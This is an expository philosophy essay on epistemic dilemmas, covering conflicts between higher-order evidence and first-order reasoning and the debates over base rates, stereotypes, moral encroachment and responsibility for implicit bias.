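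For a pilot who has to decide now, the best plan to try to follow is the more useful standard, because she can only try. This standard is less convincing as a complete account of rationality. Christensen reports Sophie Horowitz's objection that the best plans to try might include "Have a sandwich before engaging in difficult reasoning" or never believing that there is a spider nearby. The spider plan might improve the accuracy of someone who panics and stops thinking clearly whenever she believes a spider is nearby. Schoenfield could exclude the sandwich by considering only plans for responding to evidence. But never believing that a spider is nearby, whatever the evidence, is also a plan for responding to evidence, so she would need another reason to exclude it.

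On Joshua DiPaolo's view, as Hughes summarises it, an ideal reasoner should ignore evidence about her own reliability, but fallible people like us must adjust their beliefs to it. A human pilot who suspends judgement therefore complies with the norms that apply to her and faces no dilemma. Schoenfield thinks that anyone who rationally *believes* she is fallible should heed the warning too. The two views differ about a pilot whose reasoning is flawless but who has excellent evidence that it isn't. Under DiPaolo's rule, she should ignore the warning, but she has no way of knowing that she is one of the people who should.

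Declan Smithies also separates an ideal standard of rationality from a non-ideal one. Christensen objects that Aisha would then, in one sense, be perfectly rational if she stubbornly kept her conclusion. DiPaolo avoids this objection by not applying the ideal norms to people at all, but he then has to say that nothing is wrong when Aisha accepts two premises and doubts what follows from them. It is plausible that she can do no better, but less plausible that logical norms don't apply to her because she is human.

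### Requirements that can give way

Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, accepts that rational requirements conflict but denies that this puts anyone in a dilemma. On this account, the requirements are ideals that can give way to one another, and what a person ought to do, all things considered, depends on how these ideals combine.

Suppose you have accidentally promised to have dinner alone with each of two twins on the same evening. You first find the largest sets of requirements that you could satisfy together. There are two, one containing each promise. You then ought to do whatever follows from each set. Neither set requires both dinners, but satisfying either one means dining with a twin, so you ought to dine with one or the other and may not stay at home.

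Knoks applies the method to Sherlock Holmes, who has correctly concluded that the maid committed a murder. Holmes then learns that Professor Moriarty has put a drug in his tea that distorts most detectives' ability to assess evidence. Holmes is in fact one of the 5 per cent who are immune. Three ideals apply to him. He should believe that the maid did it, because the clues support this. He should believe that his evidence does not support her guilt, because this is what his knowledge of the drug suggests. And he should not hold both beliefs together. He can satisfy any two of these ideals but not all three, so he ought to satisfy two.

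This advice leaves Holmes free to ignore the drug, which seems too permissive. Knoks therefore gives the ideals weights, so that saving a drowning child, for example, outweighs a promise to have dinner. No ideal always outweighs another, since an ideal that always lost would hardly count as a requirement. If the clues call for elaborate reasoning, the warning about the drug may outweigh the clues. But if the maid had a clear motive, there are no other suspects, and a security camera recorded a murderer who looks just like her, the case is much simpler. Knoks thinks Holmes could then rationally go on believing that she did it, provided the drug is known to affect only complicated reasoning. Similarly, a pilot who has just filled her tank for a ten-minute flight has little reason to doubt that she has enough fuel, even if the air is thin.

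Knoks and Christensen give people in these conflicts much the same advice. They agree that Holmes falls short of some ideal whatever he does, and that one response can be better than the rest. Knoks calls the best response fully rational, while Christensen says it is still imperfect. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist similarly say that Sophie's duty, all things considered, is to save one child or the other. Whether something is still wrong with her choice affects how we judge it afterwards, but not what she should choose.

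Leonard's view gives less help. He also looks for the largest sets of principles that a thinker can satisfy together, but he holds that she must satisfy the correct set and that it is indeterminate which set is correct. On this view, the pilot does nothing definitely forbidden whether she lowers her confidence or ignores the warning. Christensen objects that ignoring a strong warning is definitely worse, and the table supports him on accuracy. He adds that Leonard's verdicts can depend on whether we count the rules of probability as one principle or three, which seems arbitrary. The unweighted version of Knoks's method has the same weakness, because it also depends on how we divide up the requirements.

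### Violations that nobody can rank

If Hughes is right that violations of the rationality norm and the knowledge norm are incommensurable, or too different to weigh against each other, no priority view works for the thieves. On his view, slightly stronger evidence that the painting was genuine would make suspending judgement more irrational, but would not settle whether it is worse than believing something false. If the two violations were instead equally bad, that extra evidence would make suspending judgement the worse option.

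The objection is less persuasive when a great deal is at stake on one side and very little on the other. It is hard to accept that nobody can say whether the author should give up a million beliefs to remove one error. The objection is also hard to apply to the pilot, because both norms in her case are standards for thinking well.

In the thieves' case, ranking the norms would have little practical use. Hughes mentions Mona Simion's suggestion that the knowledge norm takes precedence over the rationality norm. The thieves could not act on this, because as far as they can tell they are complying with both norms. They would go on believing that they had a Brueghel whichever norm took precedence, or if neither did.

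Ralph Wedgwood's classification allows for both kinds of case. According to Hughes's summary, Wedgwood defines a dilemma as a situation in which every available response is in some way worse than some available alternative. This is possible only if several values rank the responses differently. He separates unreal dilemmas from real ones, divides the real ones into resoluble and irresoluble, and finds only the irresoluble ones troubling. If Christensen is right, the pilot's dilemma is real but resoluble. If Hughes is right about incommensurability, the thieves' dilemma is irresoluble.

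Some of the neurologist's options are more accurate than others, even though the evidence counts against all of them. Suppose the device treats her as believing that her brain is in state S only if she is more than 90 per cent confident of it. If she is 95 per cent confident, the proposition is false and her penalty for inaccuracy is 0.95² ≈ 0.90. If she is exactly 90 per cent confident, she does not count as believing it, so it is true and her penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. If she is certain that it is false, it is true and her penalty is 1.

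Her evidence counts against all of her options, but they can be ranked by accuracy. By this measure she should be as confident as she can be without believing the proposition. She can still see that something is wrong, because if she is 90 per cent confident, the proposition is guaranteed to be true, and her evidence then supports being certain of it. She has to stop herself from drawing that conclusion, much as Conee advised.

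### Learning to live with ambivalence

Williamson does not try to rank the violations, and his advice is for epistemologists, not people in dilemmas. He illustrates the source of the conflict with the rule that we should water plants if and only if they need it. Anyone who tries to follow this rule has to rely on evidence, and this leads to a second rule, that we should water plants if there is good evidence that they need it. The two rules conflict when the evidence is misleading.

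Williamson argues against keeping only the second rule, though people can apply it more easily. He says the first rule explains why the second exists, because the point of both is that the plants should flourish. If a rule about evidence replaced the first rule, then a rule about evidence *of* evidence would replace that one, and so on without end. The second rule still matters for judging the gardener. If he sees every sign that the plants are dry and does nothing, something has gone wrong with his conduct, even if they turn out not to need water.

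Williamson thinks epistemologists who settle each conflict by picking a side are likely to reject correct norms, because following a correct norm sometimes looks bad. He compares such cases to the duck-rabbit drawing. Psychologists learn from it by explaining how it can look like both animals, rather than by deciding which one it really shows.

The gardener can accept all this without being torn. He has only his evidence to go on, so he waters the plants when it suggests they are dry. Williamson's mathematician is in a harder position, because she feels torn between her proof and her colleagues' objections. Learning to live with ambivalence may help her understand why, but she still has to decide whether to use the theorem in her next paper.

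### Whether a theory with dilemmas can guide anyone

Another objection to dilemmas is that conflicting requirements give people no guidance. Christensen replies that epistemologists may be trying to explain what rationality is, not how to become more rational. He adds that even if norms should guide people, a conflict can have a best resolution. For example, a pilot can follow the advice "Lower your confidence, although your beliefs will then be imperfect."

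The second reply is not available for a dilemma whose violations nobody can rank. In *Epistemology Without Guidance*, Hughes instead argues that the demand for guidance does not count against dilemmas on any reasonable account of guidance. If the account is strict, the demand is a problem for every theory, because every theory often fails to guide people. If it is lenient, a theory that allows dilemmas also guides people.

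On a strict account, a norm guides someone only if she acts as she does partly because the norm requires it. A diner who has never heard of the Levitical dietary laws and orders salmon instead of pork has complied with them, but they have not guided her. The rationality norm often fails to guide people in this sense. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and after an event they overestimate how predictable it was. They usually cannot detect these biases by introspection, so they do not know that their beliefs are irrational.

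Cohen and Comesaña object that on a view like Hughes's, people would face dilemmas several times an hour. Hughes thinks the number would be far higher, because on his view people have billions of constantly changing beliefs. But he adds that hidden irrationality must then be very common too, so rejecting the truth norm would not make failures of guidance rare. He also imagines Blixa, who has every sort of bias and no way of noticing any of them. Rationality requires as much of Blixa as of anyone else, but it hardly ever guides him.

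On a lenient account, a norm can guide a person who breaks it. The thieves would normally believe they had a Brueghel only if they did have one, and they reasonably think they are complying with the norm against false belief. If that is enough for guidance, both this norm and the rationality norm have guided them to the same belief.

The lenient half of the argument is more convincing because it explains why the thieves are not at a loss about what to think. The strict half shows that a theory without dilemmas also leaves people without guidance, but not that it does so as often as a theory with dilemmas. Blixa's case shows that someone could be very hard to guide, but most people could still be easier to guide than he is.

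Neither half helps the neurologist, who knows what the norm of following her evidence requires and knows that she cannot comply with it.

Daniel Greco and Susanna Rinard make a related objection, which Hughes also discusses. They argue that meeting every epistemic requirement should at least be an ideal that people can strive towards, as a runner can strive towards Eliud Kipchoge's marathon time even though she will never match it. If there are dilemmas, they say, perfect rationality is sometimes an ideal that people cannot even get closer to, like running faster than oneself.

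Hughes replies that a person can get closer to meeting all her requirements by meeting more of them, even if she can never meet them all. If his critics insist that she must be able to strive towards meeting both requirements in each conflicting pair, their objection would also rule out requirements that are merely hidden, such as the nurse's duty to give morphine to a patient who shows no sign of pain.

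The advice to meet more requirements rules out disbelief for the thieves, but it does not help them choose between belief and suspended judgement.

### The value of being rational

Smithies argues that if there were dilemmas, there would be no value in being rational. In his view, being rational means satisfying all the requirements of rationality, which is logically impossible in a dilemma, and there is "nothing of value in a logically impossible scenario".

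Christensen replies that rationality comes in degrees and that more of it is better than less. An efficient car is more valuable than an inefficient one even if no car could be perfectly efficient. More happiness is better than less even if there is no greatest possible amount. Likewise, a pilot who heeds the warning can be more rational than one who ignores it, and that has value even though neither can be perfectly rational.

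Hughes wonders whether this answers Smithies, who could agree that more of a good thing is better than less. On Hughes's reading, Smithies claims that rationality is always valuable and that nothing impossible is valuable, so rationality can never be impossible. Hughes would rather question the claim that nothing impossible is valuable. Suppose taking a drug would make you happy and not taking it would keep you healthy. Doing both is impossible, but it might be better than doing either one.

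Christensen's reply is stronger than Hughes allows, because it undermines Smithies's first step. If being rational does not mean satisfying every requirement, then a person in a dilemma can still be rational, though not perfectly so. Smithies would have to show that the value of being fairly rational depends on perfect rationality being possible, and the car example suggests that it does not. Hughes's own suggestion is harder to defend, since it is unclear what it would be like to enjoy the benefits of both taking a drug and not taking it.

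### Before and after the conflict

People can often make a conflict smaller instead of choosing which norm to break. Hughes recommends choosing sources of information carefully to avoid conflicts, much as Marcus advises arranging our lives so that fewer moral dilemmas arise. A pilot, for example, can carry oxygen and work out before takeoff how much fuel each possible route needs.

If the warning comes anyway, she can check whether it applies to her. Suppose ground control gives each of the 100 pilots a new sum and marks the answers. Impaired pilots get it right half the time and unimpaired pilots 98 per cent of the time, whether or not they got the fuel right. About 69 pilots will pass, of whom 39 are unimpaired. Passing therefore raises a pilot's chance of being unimpaired from 40 to about 57 per cent, and the chance that her fuel answer is right from 69 to 77 per cent. Five correct sums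 in a row would make her fuel answer about 96 per cent likely to be right, while failing the first sum would lower that chance to about 51 per cent.

After five correct sums, the pilot's evidence about the fuel and her evidence about herself support almost the same level of confidence, so they hardly conflict any more. The check works only because someone else marks the answers, since a pilot who marked her own might repeat her mistakes. Williamson's mathematician has a similar remedy if she can write her proof in a form that a computer can verify line by line.

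More evidence does not always help. If the neurologist sees on a scanner that her brain is in state S, she will believe it, and her brain will leave that state. She should ask a colleague to read the scanner and not tell her the result until the device is off. In the meantime, she can safely believe the biconditional that her brain is in state S if and only if she does not believe it is. The thieves could end their conflict by having an expert examine the painting, and people who expect a large ransom might well think that worth the trouble. But nothing they have seen gives them any special reason to doubt that the painting is genuine.

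A thinker who gives up a conclusion because of a warning can also note that giving it up is provisional. Amelia might write down the gauge reading and her arithmetic, and add that she is not relying on the result because she may be hypoxic. If a doctor later tells her that she was not hypoxic, she can go straight back to her conclusion. If she had written only that she was unsure about the fuel, she might have forgotten how good her reasons were.

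Marking a belief as provisional does not satisfy both norms. If Amelia lowers her confidence while the warning stands, she is still less confident than her evidence about the fuel supports, and if she keeps believing her conclusion "provisionally", she still believes it against the warning. The note is useful because it keeps a temporary doubt from becoming permanent. She can also use it to see what to check first if the doctor says that she was hypoxic after all.

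## Stereotypes and other conflicts with unjust causes

Bad luck brought the thieves and the pilot into conflict with an epistemic norm. Other conflicts may come from living in an unjust society. If most surgeons are men because people have kept women out of the profession, then the fact that someone is a woman is evidence that she is not a surgeon. A thinker who uses this evidence will misjudge the women who did become surgeons, but if she ignores it, she neglects something she knows.

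In *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, Gendler (2011) argues that people in a society structured by race suffer an epistemic loss whatever they do. Either they fail to take in facts about how jobs or crime rates differ between groups, or they take them in and then form automatic associations that they reject and must work to suppress.

### What the figures are worth

The base rate of a feature is how common it is in a group. Gendler takes an example of base-rate neglect from a CIA training manual. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80 per cent of the time reports that a Cambodian fighter shot at him, but 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. Out of 100 planes, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The chance that he is right is therefore 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, but most people put it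 well over 50 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A hospital department might have 20 surgeons, 16 of them men, and 80 nurses, 16 of them men. Of the 68 women, 4 are surgeons, so a woman whom a visitor meets there has about a 6 per cent chance of being one. For a man, the chance is 16 in 32, or 50 per cent. A visitor who ignored the person's sex would put the chance at 20 per cent for everyone. The table gives the penalties for inaccuracy, again calculated as the square of the distance between confidence and truth.

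| Person met | Visitor uses sex | Visitor ignores sex |
|---|---|---|
| 4 female surgeons | 0.886 | 0.640 |
| 64 female nurses | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| 16 male surgeons | 0.250 | 0.640 |
| 16 male nurses | 0.250 | 0.040 |
| Average for all 100 | 0.118 | 0.160 |

Using the figures makes the visitor more accurate on average, but less accurate about the female surgeons and the male nurses. If he has to guess each person's job, the figures do not increase the number he gets right. He will be right about 80 people whether he takes every man for a surgeon and every woman for a nurse, or takes everyone for a nurse. But he will misjudge different people under each policy. Under the first, he will be right about every male surgeon and wrong about every female surgeon.

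The figures also matter less as the visitor learns more. Suppose he overhears someone planning tomorrow's operation, and surgeons are ten times as likely as nurses to talk like this. The probability that the speaker is a surgeon rises to 91 per cent for a man but only 38 per cent for a woman. If he then reads "surgeon" on a badge, and surgeons are a thousand times as likely as nurses to wear one, the badge alone would make him at least 98 per cent confident in either case.

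One of Gendler's own examples involves evidence of this sort. In 1995 a woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few Black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were Black. Gendler suggests that it was perhaps rational to take him for an attendant even though he was wearing a suit. But Franklin recalled that all the attendants wore uniforms. If so, hardly any Black man in a suit at the club would have been an attendant. The woman used the wrong base rate, and closer attention to her evidence would have prevented the mistake.

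A person can also accept a figure and refuse to act on it. Gendler describes experiments in which Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people whether insurers could charge more in riskier neighbourhoods. Many people who found this acceptable rejected it once they learned that the risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. Gendler calls this epistemic self-censorship, but she grants that someone could take the figures into account and then discount them to share the burden of past injustice fairly. Such a person has made a decision about prices without ignoring any evidence.

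### Costs on both sides

Gendler lists three ways the associations harm people who have them. People are worse at recognising faces from other racial groups. They do worse on a test when something reminds them of a stereotype that their own group is bad at it. And they tire themselves out by suppressing associations they reject. In studies by Jennifer Richeson and her colleagues, white students talked to a Black or a white experimenter and then named the colours in which words were printed, ignoring the words' meanings. On average they did worse after talking to a Black experimenter, and those who most readily associated Black people with negative words did worst.

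Puddifoot (2021), in *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, doubts that the first two costs come from holding a stereotype. Merely noticing someone's race may make their face harder to remember, and a student can do badly because she knows that *other people* hold the stereotype. The tiredness seems to come from resisting the association, so Puddifoot places it with neglect of base rates on the other side of the dilemma.

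She then describes different harms of stereotyping. Alexandra Wilson, a Black barrister in Britain, has said that people at court repeatedly mistook her for a defendant. When she tried to enter a courtroom to represent a client, they told her to wait for the usher. White men are over-represented among British barristers, especially senior ones. But someone who associates the job with white men may remember Wilson's slips better than her successes, attribute those slips to a lack of ability when the real cause was a lack of time, and give too little weight to what she says. These are failures to respond to evidence about Wilson herself, and they can occur even if the stereotype is statistically accurate.

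The hospital visitor could go wrong in the same way. When he overhears a woman planning an operation, he should become 38 per cent confident she is a surgeon. If he assumes she is repeating what a surgeon told her, he may treat the remark as only twice as likely to come from a surgeon as from a nurse, and his confidence will rise only to 11 per cent. He has then counted her sex twice, in his initial confidence and in how he interprets her remark.

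Puddifoot thinks that epistemologists overlook half of this problem when they ask only where a belief came from or only what it leads to. She recommends looking at both the dispositions a person shows in acquiring a stereotype and those that result from holding it. Saul, in *Some Startling Consequences of How Stereotypes Deceive Us*, replies that any stereotype brings with it a very large number of dispositions, which depend on the rest of the person's psychology. If Saul is right, Puddifoot's approach implies that nobody can assess a single stereotype or belief on its own. This would be awkward for a dilemmist, who needs to say which attitudes violate a norm.

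Hughes notes that this conflict differs from the others in two ways. It arises only for creatures whose minds work like ours, and the problem lies in what a way of thinking leads to rather than in any one belief. The second difference makes it doubtful that this is an epistemic dilemma in the usual sense. The visitor can avoid violating any norm by being 6 per cent confident at first and 38 per cent confident after he overhears the remark. Puddifoot gives good reasons to think that people who start from the figures tend to go wrong later, but they can have this tendency without having violated a norm. At most, the visitor is like Francine at the puppet show, in that a personal limit may prevent him from meeting all the requirements, although a better thinker could.

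### Ways out

Several philosophers think people can escape even this weaker conflict. Joshua Mugg argues that holding back an association may strengthen self-control in the long run, as exercise strengthens a muscle. Madva's *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* addresses what he calls a "tragic normative dilemma", in which nobody can satisfy all their moral and epistemic requirements. According to Hughes, Madva answers that people can learn to activate stereotypes selectively, so that they know the figures without constantly having them in mind. Charles Lassiter and Nathan Ballantyne suggest changing one's surroundings so that they do not trigger the associations.

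Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that failing to reflect social inequalities is often the lesser epistemic evil, just as Christensen thinks suspending judgement is the lesser evil for the pilot. Farah and Timothy are each choosing candidates for a junior research post, and both automatically associate senior science with men. Farah removes the candidates' gender from the applications, while Timothy leaves it in. Puddifoot argues that Farah's approach is often more accurate as well as fairer, because Timothy's associations will probably distort how he reads the applications, and this often reduces his accuracy more than knowing the candidates' gender improves it.

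Her conclusion is especially plausible in this example because Timothy's figures are nearly irrelevant. They show that most senior scientists are men in a society where women hit a glass ceiling, which is little evidence that the men who apply for a junior post are more talented than the women. Farah has not ignored any evidence either, since she never had the information about gender, and no norm of belief requires people to collect all the evidence they could. The hospital visitor is in a harder position because he cannot help seeing that the person in front of him is a woman, but he can usually read her badge or ask her what she does.

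### Moral encroachment

Other philosophers deny that the evidence is strong enough to justify the unfair belief. According to moral encroachment, how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake. Suppose that 90 per cent confidence is normally enough for belief, and the visitor is 94 per cent confident that the woman he has met is a nurse. If the risk of demeaning her raises the threshold to 99 per cent, he should suspend judgement, and his moral and epistemic duties do not conflict.

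Rima Basu adds that people can wrong one another through their beliefs as well as their actions. On this view, the woman at the Cosmos Club could have wronged Franklin by taking him for an attendant even if she had never spoken to him. Basu and Mark Schroeder connect this claim with moral encroachment. On their account, a belief that would wrong someone requires stronger evidence, so a thinker who respects the evidence does not have to wrong anyone. *Social Group Moral Encroachment* (Mitova 2024) extends the idea from individuals to groups, where the stakes include the harm that dominant groups do to marginalised people and to the sharing of knowledge in general.

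One might object that moral considerations are the wrong kind of reason for belief, like the boxer's reason to believe that she will win. Defenders can answer that the stakes only help determine how much evidence is enough, and do not themselves count as evidence. They can add that evidence alone cannot determine how much is enough.

A more serious problem is that the visitor may suspend judgement about whether the woman is a nurse and still be 94 per cent confident that she is, which could affect how he treats her just as much. Sarah Moss argues that moral encroachment should apply to degrees of confidence too. But if he lowered his confidence to 80 per cent, he would be less accurate on average about the women he meets, so the original conflict would return. Moral encroachment also does not address the errors Puddifoot describes, because a person who demands very strong evidence can still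 misremember or misread what she sees. Puddifoot thinks that these errors are epistemic and that we need no moral premise to explain what is wrong with them.

### Who is to blame

Gendler traces the conflict to "the nation's legacy of racial injustice", and the people who caused an injustice seem more to blame for its effects than those who have to think in its aftermath. Someone can belong to both groups. Suppose a head of surgery who spent years rejecting women mistakes a female colleague for a nurse. He cannot excuse himself by citing the scarcity of female surgeons, because he helped cause it. On a larger scale, *Poverty, Stereotypes and Politics* describes how stereotypes about poor people influence policies that then generate misleading evidence about them.

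Fricker (2016), in *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice*, considers people who do not know they are biased. Jennifer Saul has argued that they are not to blame for biases they are unaware of or cannot control, while Holroyd, in *Responsibility for Implicit Bias*, resists the claim that people are never to blame for them. Fricker thinks both have a point, because blame depends on where the fault lies. She defines prejudice as the product of a "motivated maladjustment to the evidence", as when a wish to feel superior makes someone resist counterevidence.

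Fricker imagines a woman who assesses writing samples for an academic job and unwittingly marks the men's work higher. If her own motives distort her judgement, she is to blame unless she has an excuse. Fricker does not accept unawareness as an excuse, since we blame selfish people for selfishness they cannot see in themselves. A second assessor has no such motive, but has absorbed the bias from those around her and has no reason to suspect it. Fricker calls her a blameless conduit for prejudice, because the fault lies with the wider community. The assessor is like someone who reasonably believes a speaker who was careless with the evidence.

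Fricker recognises that few people who have heard of implicit bias could plead this today. Her account also does not apply to the visitor if he handles the figures correctly, because neither he nor anyone he learned them from has responded badly to the evidence. If he is blameless, it is because he reasoned well, whereas the second assessor is blameless even though her judgement is bad.

A community is harder to blame than a person because it may have no way of making decisions or acting. Fleisher and Šešelja, in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, propose an account of responsibility for harms that could be prevented only if the members of an unorganised group acted together. Organised groups can also go wrong even if no member is careless. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether a candidate has both the skill and the experience for a job. One member thinks she has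 both, one thinks she has only the skill, and one thinks she has only the experience. A majority accepts that she has the skill, and a majority accepts that she has the experience, but a majority denies that she has both. The committee must either contradict itself or overrule most of its members on at least one question. Joshua Brecka's chapter in Schmidt and Grajner's collection is about collective epistemic dilemmas.

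In the same collection, Mitova's *Oppressive epistemic dilemmas* (2026) looks at the people who suffer the injustice. Members of marginalised groups often face pressure to explain their oppression to others, a practice philosophers call epistemic exploitation. Mitova argues that a person in this position can follow one of two epistemic norms only by violating the other. If so, the people who demand the explanation put her in the dilemma, and it would be perverse to blame her for either violation. Those people may be to blame even if they ask out of sincere curiosity, since they could often find the answer in a book.

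### What a blameless thinker owes

Fricker argues that the second assessor is still responsible for her judgements. She should feel an epistemic form of Williams's agent-regret, and she acquires duties to put things right. She should withdraw her marks and have someone else assess the samples without seeing the names. She should also press for anonymous assessment in future. Once she has told the appointments committee about the problem, it has a duty to act too. Fricker is more cautious about training people out of their biases, because nobody yet knows which methods work reliably.

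Some of these duties are epistemic and some are moral. Suppose the assessor had underrated an essay by a woman who died two centuries ago and left no family. The assessor should still revise her opinion, because she now knows that her grounds for it were bad, but she owes nobody an apology or a job. If the candidate is alive, the assessor also has a moral duty to her, because the low mark may have deprived her of a career. Fricker says that withdrawing the mark can fulfil both kinds of duty at once.

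We can morally owe people something epistemic, such as a hearing. *Decolonial Epistemic Authority Reparations* (Mitova 2025) takes up Jennifer Lackey's idea that someone wrongly convicted of murder has a "right to be known" (roughly, a right to tell her true story and have people listen). Money would not satisfy that right. Similarly, if a medical team ignored a surgeon's warning because they took her for a nurse, an apology is not enough, and they should go back and consider what she said.

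The hospital visitor owes less. If he asks one of the four female surgeons to find him a surgeon, he should apologise, even if he had only the figures to go on. His mistake was reasonable and small, but she may hear it from every visitor who makes the same guess, while her male colleagues never do. This gives him a moral reason to ask people what they do instead of guessing. If he had guessed silently and then read her badge, he would only need to change his mind, unless Basu's view applies to his guess and he had already wronged her by making it. Even then, telling her might only add to the times she has had to hear it.
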